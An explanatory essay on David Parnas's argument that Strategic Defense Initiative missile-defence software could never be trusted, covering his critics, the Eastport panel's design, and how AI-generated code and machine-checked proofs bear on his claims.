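# David Parnas's argument that Star Wars missile-defence software could never be trusted

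## What Parnas claimed, and why he resigned

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon nicknamed "Star Wars", was a United States research programme on defence against nuclear missiles that grew out of a speech by President Ronald Reagan on 23 March 1983. In June 1985 David Parnas, a software engineer with long experience of Navy aircraft software, resigned from a Pentagon panel that advised on the programme's computing. He argued that nobody could ever have good grounds for trusting the software that would run the defence, and he explained why in eight short essays. University teachers later used the dispute as a case study in safety-critical software, meaning software whose failure can kill or injure people or do comparable harm.

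American security in 1983 rested on deterrence, the threat to answer a nuclear attack with another. Reagan (1983), in *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, asked scientists to replace it with a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and warned that this would probably take decades. Computers would have to direct most of the fighting, since an attack might last only half an hour. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, listed what their programs, which engineers call battle-management software, would have to do. They would have to warn of an attack, work out where it came from and where it was going, and compute each missile's path. They would also have to tell warheads from decoys, assign targets to sensors and weapons through every phase of flight, control each weapon in detail, and judge after each shot whether it had destroyed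 its target.

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon office that ran the programme, invited Parnas in May 1985 to join its Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management. Mohr (1985), in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, reported that the panel paid its nine members $1,000 a day. Parnas was a professor at the University of Victoria in British Columbia. He had advised the Naval Research Laboratory since the early 1970s and had helped develop the battle computer program for the A-7 fighter-bomber. After attending the panel's first meeting, he spent two weeks writing papers on the problems it would have to solve, and concluded that the panel would not solve them. On 28 June he sent SDIO his resignation with the papers attached.

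Parnas made one main point in each:

1. Software is less reliable than the products of older engineering fields, and skill alone cannot close the gap. Programs have too many states to test one by one, and the mathematics that serves other engineers does not fit them.
2. Nobody could trust the SDI software, because of six features of the battle-management task. Among them are targets that nobody can describe in advance and the lack of any realistic test.
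3. Most programmers work by writing down what the computer should do first, then next, and so on. That method fails when many things happen at once, and military software becomes usable only through trial, error and repair.
4. Better methods of software engineering reduce errors without eliminating them, and they depend on experience with similar systems. Nobody had any experience of SDI battle management.
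5. Artificial intelligence offers no special technique for the job, and programs built from human experts' rules of thumb deserve less trust than ordinary ones.
6. Automatic programming, in which a computer generates a program from a statement of what it must do, cannot help when nobody can write a statement worth trusting.
7. Program verification, the mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires, had succeeded only with small programs. Without a sound specification, a proof would mean little anyway.
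8. The Defense Department buys software research badly, so useful by-products could not justify the programme.

In the eighth essay he also wrote that no member of the panel had built real battle-management software and that all of them stood to profit if SDI continued. The remark about profit explains some of his anger, but it does not affect whether the other seven essays are right.

His reasons for leaving were partly moral. In his resignation letter he wrote that scientists and engineers had a duty to tell the President that "we have no technological magic" of the kind he had asked for. He developed the point in *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility* (Parnas, 1988). In an interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987), he described colleagues who knew that Reagan's version of SDI was not real but backed it because the money was good for their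 laboratories. An expert who takes the fee while believing the goal is unreachable helps to mislead the people paying. But this argument applies only to experts who share his technical judgement. Charles Seitz, a Caltech computer scientist who stayed on the panel, told the Los Angeles Times that he was not convinced either way (*Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*, 1985), and someone in that position could keep advising in good conscience.

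### The exact claim

Parnas ended the second essay by writing that we would "never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". *“Star Wars” Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002), which describes a university course on the dispute, restates the conclusion similarly, saying that nobody can build SDI software that people could confidently expect to work correctly when they need it. In a 1985 debate at MIT, Parnas suggested an everyday measure of how much confidence he meant, which is the confidence you have that your car will start when you turn the key.

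Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice president at Bell Laboratories, complained to a Senate subcommittee in December 1985 that some critics wanted perfect software, and argued that a large system could compensate for its errors. Parnas spoke on the other side at the same hearing (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*). The complaint may be fair to some critics, but Parnas asked only for software that could be trusted, and people trust cars that are not perfect.

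Even if Parnas was right, teams might well write millions of lines of code, install them and declare the system ready. Jim Horning, a computer scientist who spent a day with the panel that August, would not have taken responsibility for producing the software, but he could not say flatly that no software would ever control a missile defence. He thought it depended on how much function, coordination and reliability people demanded. He expected reliability to suffer most, because it is the hardest property for buyers to see before deployment.

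It also does not follow that the software would fail, since a program that nobody has good reason to trust may still work when it is needed. Parnas blurred this distinction when he spoke to reporters. He told the Los Angeles Times that Star Wars research "is going to fail" and that he did not believe anybody would build the system, which went further than anything he had argued for. Even in his essays, he wrote that, given the job and all the resources he wanted, "I could not do it". That fits the rest of his case if "it" means building a system he could vouch for.

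Whether missile defence is good policy is a separate question. In 1985 Parnas said that his conclusions did not rest on political judgements and that he had no general objection to weapons development. By early 1987 he opposed SDI as policy too, arguing that it would provoke countermeasures and more nuclear weapons, but that argument needs different evidence. People can also accept his technical claim and still want the system. Bowyer cites Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary in 2001, who argued that even a missile defence that did not work properly would make an adversary think twice.

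Parnas's claim rules out Reagan's goal of replacing deterrence with a missile shield. Parnas (1986) argued in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* that a country that cannot trust its defence cannot give up deterrence. A shield can complicate an attacker's plans without being trustworthy. But if it is to replace the threat of retaliation, it must be trustworthy, and its owners must know that it is before they dismantle their own missiles.

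### The exchange with John McCarthy

John McCarthy of Stanford, a founder of artificial intelligence research and an originator of methods for proving programs correct, wrote the sharpest early reply. In a letter drafted on 31 July, McCarthy (1985) accused the critics of "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against SDI. An official study had put the SDI program at 6 to 10 million instructions. As a counterexample, McCarthy wrote that the telephone company AT&T had switched on a program of 50 million lines, with some 14,000 interconnections against an estimated 4,500 for SDI, and that it had worked from the start. In a draft *Statement on SDI* (1985) from the following week, he denied that any principle of computer science limits how many correct lines people can write.

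*RISKS-1.2* (Neumann, 1985), an issue of an electronic digest on the dangers of computer systems, reprinted an exchange between McCarthy and Parnas. On 14 August McCarthy wrote on a Stanford bulletin board that no accepted body of principles allows anyone to conclude that a mathematically possible program "cannot be written and debugged". He added that he did not know the software engineering literature. Parnas replied the next day that McCarthy had criticised essays he had not read. He said his own position was the "much weaker and safer" one that we cannot know that the program has been debugged. He argued that even the shortest exact description of what a large program does is enormous, and that we have no way of knowing that the specification is right.

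McCarthy was right that no theorem forbids a working SDI program. Parnas replied that nobody had claimed one did, but some critics had talked as if they believed it. *Science* had quoted the computer scientist Anthony Ralston as seeing no prospect, in any foreseeable future, of anyone writing that many correct lines, and Parnas himself had spoken to the press of "very fundamental mathematical problems". McCarthy's objection answers those statements but not the claim in Parnas's essays, because the fact that a correct program can exist gives nobody a reason to believe that a particular program is correct. The telephone example likewise answers only those who think that sheer size is fatal. Parnas said that his argument did not depend on size, and he told the Senate subcommittee that the telephone network had seen extensive use and had no enemy trying to make it fail.

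Parnas established less than his phrase "fundamental computer science reasons" suggests. He proved no lower bound on the description of a battle-management program. His doubt about the specification rests on facts about war, mainly that the enemy chooses the weapons and tactics, and a computer scientist has no special authority on those. The rest of his argument is the engineering judgement of someone who had built comparable software, which is respectable evidence. Peter Karp, another contributor to the Stanford discussion, put it well: theory settled nothing either way, so it was more useful to ask experienced people how likely they thought an adequate program was.

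McCarthy later went beyond his first point. In *RISKS-1.10* (Neumann, 1985), he gave his opinion that if the physics allowed a good defence, "the programs can be written and verified", with effort and some help from computer-checked proofs. This contradicts Parnas, but McCarthy did not explain how anyone would verify a program against an attack that nobody can specify.

McCarthy and Parnas were also arguing about who may speak for a science. *Speaking as scientists*, a study of the physicists and computer professionals in the Star Wars debate, found that physicists had some common ground in natural laws, while computing stayed divided between theory and practice. McCarthy looked for such a law in computing and found none, whereas Parnas was reporting what happens when people build large programs.

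### Why software differs from other engineering products

Underneath the particular case against SDI lies a general premise about software, which Parnas set out in his first essay. He began with systems whose behaviour continuous functions describe, such as most mechanical structures and analog circuits. A small change in what goes in produces a small change in what comes out. If a beam sags 10 millimetres under ten tonnes and 11 under eleven, an engineer can say roughly what it will do under ten and a half without trying it. A few measurements therefore cover a whole range. (Parnas put this a little strongly, since a continuous response can still be steep, and an overloaded column buckles all at once. Engineers guard against that by keeping each part within its normal operating range, a condition he did include.)

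Digital systems move between separate states, so nothing guarantees that behaviour in one state resembles behaviour in the next. Before computers, this did little harm because a switching circuit had few enough states for engineers to test every one. Computer hardware has vastly more states, but manufacturers build it from many copies of small circuits whose designs they can test exhaustively. Hardware design errors do occur, usually in the parts that do not repeat.

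Software has a huge number of states but little repetition. Programmers seldom have a reason to write the same piece of code thousands of times, so testing one part reveals little about the others. A tiny difference in input can also send a program down a different path. For example, a program that classes every object above a certain speed as a warhead will classify two objects differently if their speeds fall on either side of that threshold, however close those speeds are.

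As an illustration, suppose that a program's behaviour depends on 100 independent yes-or-no conditions. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A machine that tried a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Real programs depend on far more than 100 conditions.

So nobody will test a large program exhaustively, and faster computers will not change that. But there can be other grounds for confidence. Suppose the same 100 conditions fall into 20 groups of five, and no group affects another. Each group has 32 combinations, so 640 tests cover everything. A mathematical proof can deal with all the cases at once, just as a line of algebra holds for every number. A long record of successful use is also evidence, provided that future use resembles past use. If the number of states were enough to make software untrustworthy, the aircraft programs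 that Parnas had spent years on would be untrustworthy too.

Parnas had worked on both of the first two remedies. Dividing a program into modules, small parts that programmers can analyse separately, clearly helps. But the modules in a real system still affect one another, and there are so many that their interactions cause surprises. Finding a good division is also hard for anyone who has not built something similar. In 1977 the Navy asked Parnas to rebuild one of its real-time programs by the best academic methods, so it could compare the two versions. He expected the work to take two to four years, but in 1985 it was still going on, and he had not yet shown that the methods led to reliable code that was also fast and compact enough.

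Logic can describe discontinuous behaviour, and many researchers hoped it would do for software what continuous mathematics does for bridges. Parnas found that the formulas for real programs were too complex for programmers or the computers of the day to handle, and were often harder to understand than the programs themselves. This part of his argument could become outdated, because the size of formula that people and machines can manage may change. The difference between continuous and discontinuous behaviour is permanent, as he said, but he predicted only that 20 more years of research would not be enough.

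That left a record of use, which Parnas thought was how people had always come to trust software. Programmers do not expect a program to be right the first time. They spend at least as long testing and correcting it as writing it, and companies release it when new errors turn up slowly enough for management to accept. Parnas had seen debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam, and the Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter. A missile defence would get its first real use in a war that might be over within an hour, too soon for programmers to fix the errors it exposed.

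## Could the system be tested, or redesigned so that it could?

Aircraft programs face the same general software difficulties as missile defence. In his second essay, Parnas made the case against SDI in particular by listing six features of the battle-management task and drawing a consequence from each.

| Feature of the task | What Parnas inferred | Main source of the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can know before the battle how the targets and decoys will behave | Programmers must guess when they decide how to recognise targets and filter noise, and wrong guesses are likely to leave "subtle but fatal errors" | The enemy |
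| Nobody can predict which computers, sensors, weapons and links will still be working | Software that carries on when parts fail has never succeeded under such conditions | The enemy |
| Nobody can test the system realistically before its first use | No knowledgeable person would have much faith in it | The enemy, and the nature of nuclear war |
| The war would last 30 to 90 minutes | Programmers would have no time to correct the errors it exposed | The length of the war |
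| The program must meet strict deadlines under an unknown workload | Nobody can work out the worst case, so nobody can be confident that the program will keep up | The enemy |
| Many sensors and weapons have their own software, which keeps changing | The project would be larger than any before it, and harder with every added part and connection | Size |

Most of this uncertainty comes from the enemy. At a debate at Stanford in December 1985, the physicist Richard Garwin described how an attacker could make targets harder to identify. Dave Caulkins of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an organisation critical of SDI, published his impressions of the debate in the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985). Garwin suggested that the Soviet Union could launch its old rockets as decoys and make the real missiles fly like them. It could also put warheads on a few of the decoys, so that the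 defence could not ignore them even if it could distinguish them from the real missiles.

The attacker also determines how many objects the system must track. Suppose a computer takes a tenth of a millisecond to update its track of one object and must update every track ten times a second, so it can follow at most 1,000 objects. If the attacker releases 1,500, the program has to drop or delay some of them. Programmers who do not know the largest number of objects the program will face cannot show that it will keep up.

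Parnas accepted that software can sometimes keep working when parts of a system are lost. He had seen this only where past experience showed which failures to expect, failures were rare and independent of one another, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. He thought a missile defence would meet none of these conditions.

Parnas said that his argument did not depend on the program's size. It depends mainly on the unknown targets, the lack of a realistic test and the lack of time for repairs, which Bowyer chose as premises when he reconstructed the argument for students. These premises support one another. Engineers who know what conditions a program will meet can sometimes check it by analysis. If they do not know, they can test it under real conditions, or put it into service and correct it as it fails. Parnas argued that SDI's programmers could do none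 of these things.

An unknown specification is not enough by itself to show that software can never be trusted. Designers of fighter aircraft do not know exactly what enemy pilots will do, but they can fly the aircraft in conditions close to battle and change the software afterwards. Bowyer also considered a shorter version of the argument that leaves this out. In that version, nobody can know whether they have written the right specification, because nobody can know what the system must do.

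### Systems that nobody has fully tested

Several people replied that engineers already rely on systems they have never fully tested. A *Boston Globe* story said that a realistic test of SDI "would require a practice nuclear war". Martin Moore, a software analyst at RCA, objected in a message that Neumann (1985) reprinted in the *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*. Moore had written most of the central software for the range-safety system at Cape Canaveral, which destroys missiles that stray towards populated areas. A full test of that system would mean blowing up a missile on purpose. Moore judged the risk of failure acceptably low, even though the system could kill thousands of people by failing to act or destroy a space shuttle by acting wrongly.

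This shows that engineers can sometimes do without a full test, but almost everything else about the job makes it easier. They can check the computers and radio links without destroying anything. They know the missile and its planned path, and nobody is trying to fool them. If they find a fault, they can delay the launch to fix it.

The telephone network is a bigger example, and as McCarthy (1985) pointed out, nobody had ever tested its program in "battle" either. A study by Kuhn (1997), of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is good evidence that telephone software is reliable. Kuhn found that software errors caused only 2 percent of the US public network's downtime. But he also found that human intervention was one key to this reliability, and that the average software failure lasted 119 minutes, longer than the entire war Parnas had in mind. Telephone engineers see normal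 traffic every day and repair faults as they appear, and a caller who is cut off can dial again.

The nuclear deterrent is the hardest case for Parnas's argument, because people trust it even though nobody has tested it at full scale, nobody could repair it during a war, and an enemy would try to defeat it. The remaining members of his old panel explained this trust in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), which they sent to SDIO that December. If a missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect a similar proportion of hits in a war, because one missile's malfunction does not usually cause another's. The United States also keeps several kinds of nuclear force, so a countermeasure against one leaves the others usable.

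The lack of a full-scale test is therefore not enough by itself to make a system untrustworthy. Planners can do without one if they have good reason to expect the whole to perform like its parts. They have such a reason for missiles, which fly separately to targets chosen beforehand. A defence has to react to whatever the enemy sends, and in the 1985 designs its parts depended heavily on one another.

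### The Eastport design

The panel accepted more of Parnas's case than its favourable conclusion suggests. When Jim Horning visited on 13 August 1985, its members already agreed that existing techniques could not produce the software outlined in the Fletcher report, an earlier official study. They wanted to know whether they could turn the problem into one programmers could solve. Richard Lipton, a Princeton computer scientist on the panel, asked how critics could call a proposal impossible before the panel knew what it would propose.

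The Fletcher report's model gave every sensor and weapon all the information relevant to its task. The report had presented this as an ideal for estimating computing needs, but contractors followed it closely. They designed the sensors and weapons first and treated the battle-management computing as a late addition that would cost less than 5 percent of the total. The Eastport Study Group judged that such designs needed overly sophisticated software and that nobody could test them adequately.

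They preferred something closer to an army, in which the commander-in-chief does not direct every soldier. Satellites carrying sensors and weapons would form battle groups, whose membership would change as the satellites orbited. A group might be several satellites within a few hundred kilometres of one another. They would combine their sensor readings every 10 milliseconds or so to track nearby missiles, and send a condensed picture up the chain of command, where commanders might see a new one every second. The commanders would still decide which groups could fire, but the groups would not wait for detailed instructions.

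This design wastes some ammunition, because two platforms may shoot at the same missile while neither shoots at another. The panel studied the boost phase, the few minutes when a missile's engines are burning. Its preliminary analysis and simulations indicated that platforms choosing their own targets would need about 20 percent more shots than a perfectly coordinated system. The panel thought simpler software was worth the extra shots. The design would also let engineers test each group separately and infer that the whole defence would work, as they already did with missiles.

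The members proposed simulation on an unusual scale for what they could not test directly. Several teams would build simulators and compare the results, while "red teams" invented attacks. The simulators would introduce faults on purpose, a practice that had worked well for NASA. Testing would continue in orbit, where engineers would send simulated data to a battle group's sensors and simulate the effects of its weapons. The real software, running on the real computers, would then fight a simulated attack. The panel expected this to replace most, but not all, traditional testing.

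Such exercises would catch many errors, especially those that appear only when the equipment works together. But a simulated attack can contain only what somebody has thought of. If the simulator and the software rely on the same mistaken estimate of Soviet decoys, the software will pass the test and fail in the war. Somebody at Horning's meeting suggested putting the software in orbit five or ten years before the weapons, to watch and debug it. The reply was that this would leave the software's most important modes untested.

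In Horning's experience, a new set of problems takes over with every tenfold increase in a program's size, so experiments with million-line prototypes could not guarantee success with ten million lines. The panel's answer was to make the groups so independent that adding more of them would not create a larger program in the sense that worried Horning. At a debate at MIT that autumn, the panel's chairman, Danny Cohen, suggested that size might even become "an asset rather than a liability", according to *Star Wars*, Bowyer's review of the video recording.

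However, the groups could not be independent throughout the battle. After the boost phase, warheads and decoys coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The panel wanted groups to share information during this period to stop too many warheads from converging on one area. It expected this to substantially reduce the number of warheads that got through, but admitted that engineers would have to rely on simulation to test the software for it. The panel's 20 percent estimate does not cover this phase, when warheads are hardest to tell from decoys.

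Charles Seitz and Cohen defended the design at MIT against Parnas and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. Weizenbaum argued that nobody can write software for a system whose specification they cannot know in advance. In Bowyer's reconstruction, Seitz argued that engineers understand hierarchies well, and that a hierarchy suits both the flow of information and the physical layout of the satellites. He also argued that it divides the software into modules that are easier to make reliable. Cohen cited the space shuttle as an example of large, complex software. Parnas answered that NASA can postpone a launch up to the last second, but the President cannot ask the Soviet Union to postpone a war.

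Bowyer simplifies the exchange to Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it". He thinks most students will find Parnas's argument essentially correct and unrefuted. Bowyer's account is harsh on the panel's written report, which gave testing as a main reason for choosing the design. But Seitz's premises, as Bowyer gives them, support only the conclusion that a hierarchy would make the software more reliable and easier to test, not that anyone could learn enough from the tests to trust it.

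### Whether the parts would fail independently

At Stanford, Lipton took the idea of independence furthest by proposing to have no overall battle-management system. Each platform would carry its own sensors, weapons and computers, and would treat messages from other platforms as advice. Different companies would write the software, and Lipton joked that the KGB could write some of it. He compared the result to the American banking system, which works reasonably well although nobody has tested it as a whole.

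By Caulkins's account, Parnas answered that a collection of platforms is still a system, whatever its designers call it, and that the task was so difficult that the platforms would have to share all the information they could get. He also criticised the usual argument for several layers of defence, one for each stage of a missile's flight. That argument depends on the layers failing independently, which nobody had proved and he thought probably false.

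An example with invented success rates shows how much the outcome depends on the layers being independent. If 9,000 warheads, roughly the Soviet total given at the debate, meet three independent layers that each stop 90 percent, 9 get through. If a new disguise hides 5 percent of the warheads from every layer, about 460 get through, even though any one layer, alone against the whole attack, would stop more than 85 percent of it.

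A shared software fault could be worse. A defence might fire 1,000 interceptors at 1,000 warheads, with each interceptor having an 80 percent chance of success. If their failures are independent, they will destroy about 800 warheads, and almost never fewer than 750. But if there is also a 10 percent chance that all the interceptors share a fault that disables them only when hundreds fire together, there is a 10 percent chance that they destroy nothing. Engineers who test them one at a time may see 16 successes in 20 with or without the fault, and buying more interceptors will not remove it.

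Bowyer's students tend to accept Parnas's argument about a massive Soviet attack but think that a defence against a few missiles might work. Bowyer suggests that they are imagining a system with plenty of spare capacity. Spare capacity helps when interceptors fail separately, but it gives no protection against a fault that they all share.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. AT&T's long-distance network, McCarthy's own example, later suffered one when a software fault disrupted it on 15 January 1990. The company had duplicate processors and alternative routes, but BTW Media points out that redundancy offers no guarantee when all the equipment runs the same code and reacts in the same way to the same messages.

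The panel recognised this danger and recommended that different suppliers build different parts of the defence, so that they would be unlikely to repeat each other's errors. It also wanted research into whether separate teams of programmers tend to make the same mistakes, which would weaken the case for this approach. Using different suppliers should help with ordinary coding errors, but it would help much less if they all relied on the same intelligence report and that report was wrong about Soviet decoys.

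Parnas did not show that the battle groups would fail together. When he told a story about a fraudulent cheque that two banks had passed back and forth, Lipton made the fair reply that the banking system had not collapsed. But banks learn about fraud from losses they can survive. Parnas's claim about confidence requires only that nobody had good evidence that the groups would fail independently in the conditions that mattered.

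Official studies gave him some support. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, published *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software*. Its analysts thought dependable software would be very hard to produce because realistic testing was so difficult. They found a "significant probability" that software problems would cause the defence to fail catastrophically. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* disputed this finding. But SDIO's own study, *Strategic Defense Initiative Organization software testing initiative*, also found gaps between the testing the system would need and the technology likely to be available.

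### How much trust the defence needed

A significant probability of catastrophic failure rules out Reagan's goal, but not every use of a defence. The Eastport panel expected the first deployments only to stop enough warheads to "enhance Soviet attack uncertainties". It hoped that by 2000–2010 a fuller system would leave no Soviet planner reasonably sure of a successful attack. McCarthy similarly wrote in his drafts, "Perfection is not required in order to have a deterrent effect" (McCarthy (1985), in *Computing for SDI*). Horning had arrived assuming that the need for strict reliability was part of what made the task hard, but found panel members willing to relax that requirement. One opinion he noted was that the system "doesn't have to actually work, just be a credible deterrent".

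The difference became public in *Science* in 1986, after the magazine published an article on the software dispute. One critic, Herbert Lin of MIT, had taken up the problem before Parnas resigned. In February 1985 he circulated a draft whose title included the question of whether military software for missile defence was "an insoluble problem?", but he dropped the question from the final title, *Software for ballistic missile defense* (Lin, 1985). In 1986 he objected to treating deterrence as the primary goal. Parnas (1986) also wrote to the magazine, in *Star Wars Software*. Cohen and Seitz (1986) replied under the same title that the word "deterrence" appeared only three times in the Eastport report, and that proposing national policy had not been their job.

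The panel was entitled to leave policy to others, but its report had concluded that a "trustworthy" defence was possible, and nobody can judge that without knowing what people would trust it to do. The panel's description of early deployments also implies a much lower standard than Reagan's.

Parnas accepted at Stanford that the Soviet Union would have to plan as if the defence might work, even if Americans could not trust it. He expected the consequences to be bad for the United States, but that is a judgement about policy. He and the panel disagreed less on the technical point than they seemed to. In the example of the 1,000 interceptors, an attacker has a 90 percent chance of losing most of the warheads in a first strike, which is a good reason to hesitate. But a country that has given up its own missiles has a 10 percent chance of having no protection at all, and about 200 warheads get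 through even when the software works. In a real system, nobody would know whether the chance of a shared fault was 1 percent, 10 percent or 50 percent.

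## Would AI, automatic programming or mathematical proof solve the problem?

Some people in the SDI programme agreed that human programmers could not write the software, and expected computers to do it instead. Major Simon Worden of the SDI office said, "We're going to be developing new artificial intelligence systems to write the software." Worden added that debugging "would have to be AI too". Herbert Lin quoted the remark in *Technology Review*, and Neumann reprinted it in August 1985 with other messages on the dispute. Parnas devoted three of his essays to such hopes. By Horning's account, even the panel Parnas had left agreed that AI, automatic programming and proof together would not be enough. Computers can now do much of what Parnas thought impractical, but they still cannot supply the information about the enemy that his argument says is missing.

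### Artificial intelligence

AI could write the software for a missile defence, as Worden wanted, or it could be part of that software and pick out the warheads. Parnas's essay on AI is mostly about the second use.

Parnas complained that people used the term "artificial intelligence" for two different things. He defined AI-1 as the use of computers to solve problems that previously only human intelligence could solve. What counts as AI-1 changes over time, since people in the Middle Ages thought arithmetic required intelligence and now it seems mechanical. AI-2 is a set of techniques in which programmers ask human experts for their rules of thumb and write a program that follows them. A speech-recognition program that relies on probability theory instead of such rules is AI-1 but not AI-2.

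Parnas admired some AI-1 work, but thought it was ordinary science applied to one problem at a time and offered nothing special for battle management. He considered AI-2 dangerous because experts' rules turn out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate, and programmers respond to each failure by adding another rule. For example, a program might treat every tumbling object as a decoy. After it misses a tumbling warhead, the programmers add an exception for large objects, and later an exception to that exception. Eventually nobody can predict what the program will do with a new kind of object. Parnas had read that the program enthusiasts always cited as a success, which chose configurations for VAX computers, had become a "maintenance nightmare".

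Rules of thumb for SDI would also have to come from experts, and Parnas doubted that anyone could reliably tell warheads from decoys by looking at objects in ballistic flight.

Engineers build most AI in 2026 by giving a neural network many examples and adjusting the numbers inside it until its answers are good enough, rather than by writing down experts' rules. Parnas's complaints about inconsistent rules therefore apply only to the AI-2 systems of his time. His view of AI-1 is also out of date, because the same general methods now produce systems that can write programs and prove theorems.

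Training also partly overcomes the lack of experts. The crew of a test range know which object is the warhead because they launched it, and a network trained on recordings of such tests might find differences that no human would notice. But the recordings would show only American decoys, or American guesses about Soviet ones. An enemy can keep its best decoys secret until the day of the attack, so the network would have no examples of them to learn from.

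Parnas's complaint that "One never knows when the program will fail" still applies to neural networks. Nobody can work out from a large network's weights how it will treat an unfamiliar object. Engineers usually correct its mistakes with more training, which is still trial and error and can change its behaviour in cases it used to get right.

### Automatic programming

Parnas thought that "automatic programming" had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers already had, though the phrase suggests that a computer could generate the program and so avoid programmers' mistakes. The oldest paper he knew on the subject, by Saul Gorn in the 1940s, proposed that a programmer type a short code such as CLA and let the computer punch the right holes in a paper tape. Later the phrase referred to languages such as Fortran, which let programmers write something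 closer to algebra.

Parnas saw two possibilities for automatic programming. If the specification describes the steps of a calculation, writing it is programming, and little has changed. If it describes only the result, the computer has to find the steps itself, and programs produced this way were usually far too slow for a system with strict deadlines. People also make mistakes in specifications, just as they do in programs. Nobody had the information needed to write a trustworthy specification for SDI.

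The first part of this argument has held up poorly. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, often from requests in plain English that don't list the steps. This is a much bigger change than Parnas expected, and Worden's prediction that AI would write software came true about 40 years later.

AI can debug software too. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case at the AI company Anthropic. Boris Cherny, who leads its programming tool Claude Code, had an AI model restate the code of another Anthropic product in formal languages suited to mathematical checking. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of corrections, some for errors that depend on the order of events. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, call the result good news but point out that it does not establish whether the code is correct.

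To debug a program, someone must be able to recognise a wrong answer, which is harder when the program doesn't crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs, in which software breaks unwritten rules about how it should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. It compares four ways of finding these bugs with language models and reports that the simplest methods worked best. So AI can find some errors that don't cause a crash. But the model has to work out what the program ought to do, and it can't learn what a secret Soviet decoy looks like from the code or its documentation.

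A computer can also translate instructions into a program, with a proof that the translation is correct. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts the CompCert compiler of 2005 among the first major successes in verifying software on a large scale. A compiler turns a program that people can read into instructions for a machine, so it does automatic programming in Parnas's sense. The proof shows that CompCert preserves the meaning of the original program, including any mistakes in it, such as an instruction to ignore a warhead.

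### Mathematical proof

Parnas gave five reasons why proof would not rescue SDI:

1. **Size.** The programs he had seen people prove correct were well under 500 lines long and did tidy mathematical tasks.
2. **Specifications.** A proof compares a program with a specification. SDI did not have one, and any that people wrote might be wrong or incomplete.
3. **Errors in proofs.** Long, complex proofs that only their authors read are unreliable.
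4. **Concurrency.** The most practical methods worked only for programs that do one thing at a time.
5. **Damage.** Nobody could prove that a program would work after an enemy had destroyed unknown parts of its equipment.

A team in Australia overcame the first and third of these for a program of practical importance. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports a proof for the kernel of an operating system, the central part that has unlimited access to the hardware. The team wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel does, then a more detailed one of how it does it. They proved that the detailed specification follows the abstract one, and that 8,700 lines of C code follow the detailed one. (The research group, Trustworthy Systems, counts 7,500 verified lines because it leaves out the code that starts the machine.) The proof ran to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years.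 It shows that the kernel never crashes and always behaves as specified, provided that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code work properly.

AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

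The guarantee is narrower than that figure may suggest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs for 239 small test programs that call the libraries. Each proof shows that the compiled program will finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers wrote into the code). A library that decodes pictures could therefore return the wrong picture every time and still satisfy the guarantee. The proofs assume a program that does one thing at a time, a fixed amount of memory, and mathematical models of the Linux operating system and a RISC-V processor. Claude corrected some libraries before proving anything about them, and could not complete the proof for some other targets. The work took a few weeks, but this is not directly comparable with seL4's 20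 person-years, because seL4's proof covers everything the kernel does.

An input of nearly 64 megabytes contains about half a billion bits, so there are more than 2⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, far too many to test. Parnas was right that large programs have too many states to test one by one, but mathematical proof now solves that problem in programs people actually use.

#### Size and unread proofs

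These programs are still much smaller than SDI's would have been. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 processor instructions. The official estimate for SDI was 6 to 10 million instructions, several hundred times as many. The libraries are also separate from one another, whereas much of the difficulty in SDI lay in how the parts would interact.

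Engineers can avoid some of this difficulty by proving only the most important parts correct. Klein, in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, proposed using the seL4 kernel to gain assurance about particular properties of systems of around a million lines of code. A trustworthy kernel can keep the parts of a system from interfering with one another, so a fault in a display program, for example, need not affect the controls. Such isolation would have been useful in missile defence too, but it would not have ensured that the program for distinguishing warheads from decoys, one of the most important parts, gave the right answers.

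Changes also took a lot of work to verify. Klein and colleagues found that adding one awkward feature, which altered less than 5 percent of the code, required about a person-year of re-verification. Parnas expected SDI's sensors and weapons to keep changing for years, so this would have been a serious burden in 2009. The burden is much smaller if AI can redo a proof in days or weeks.

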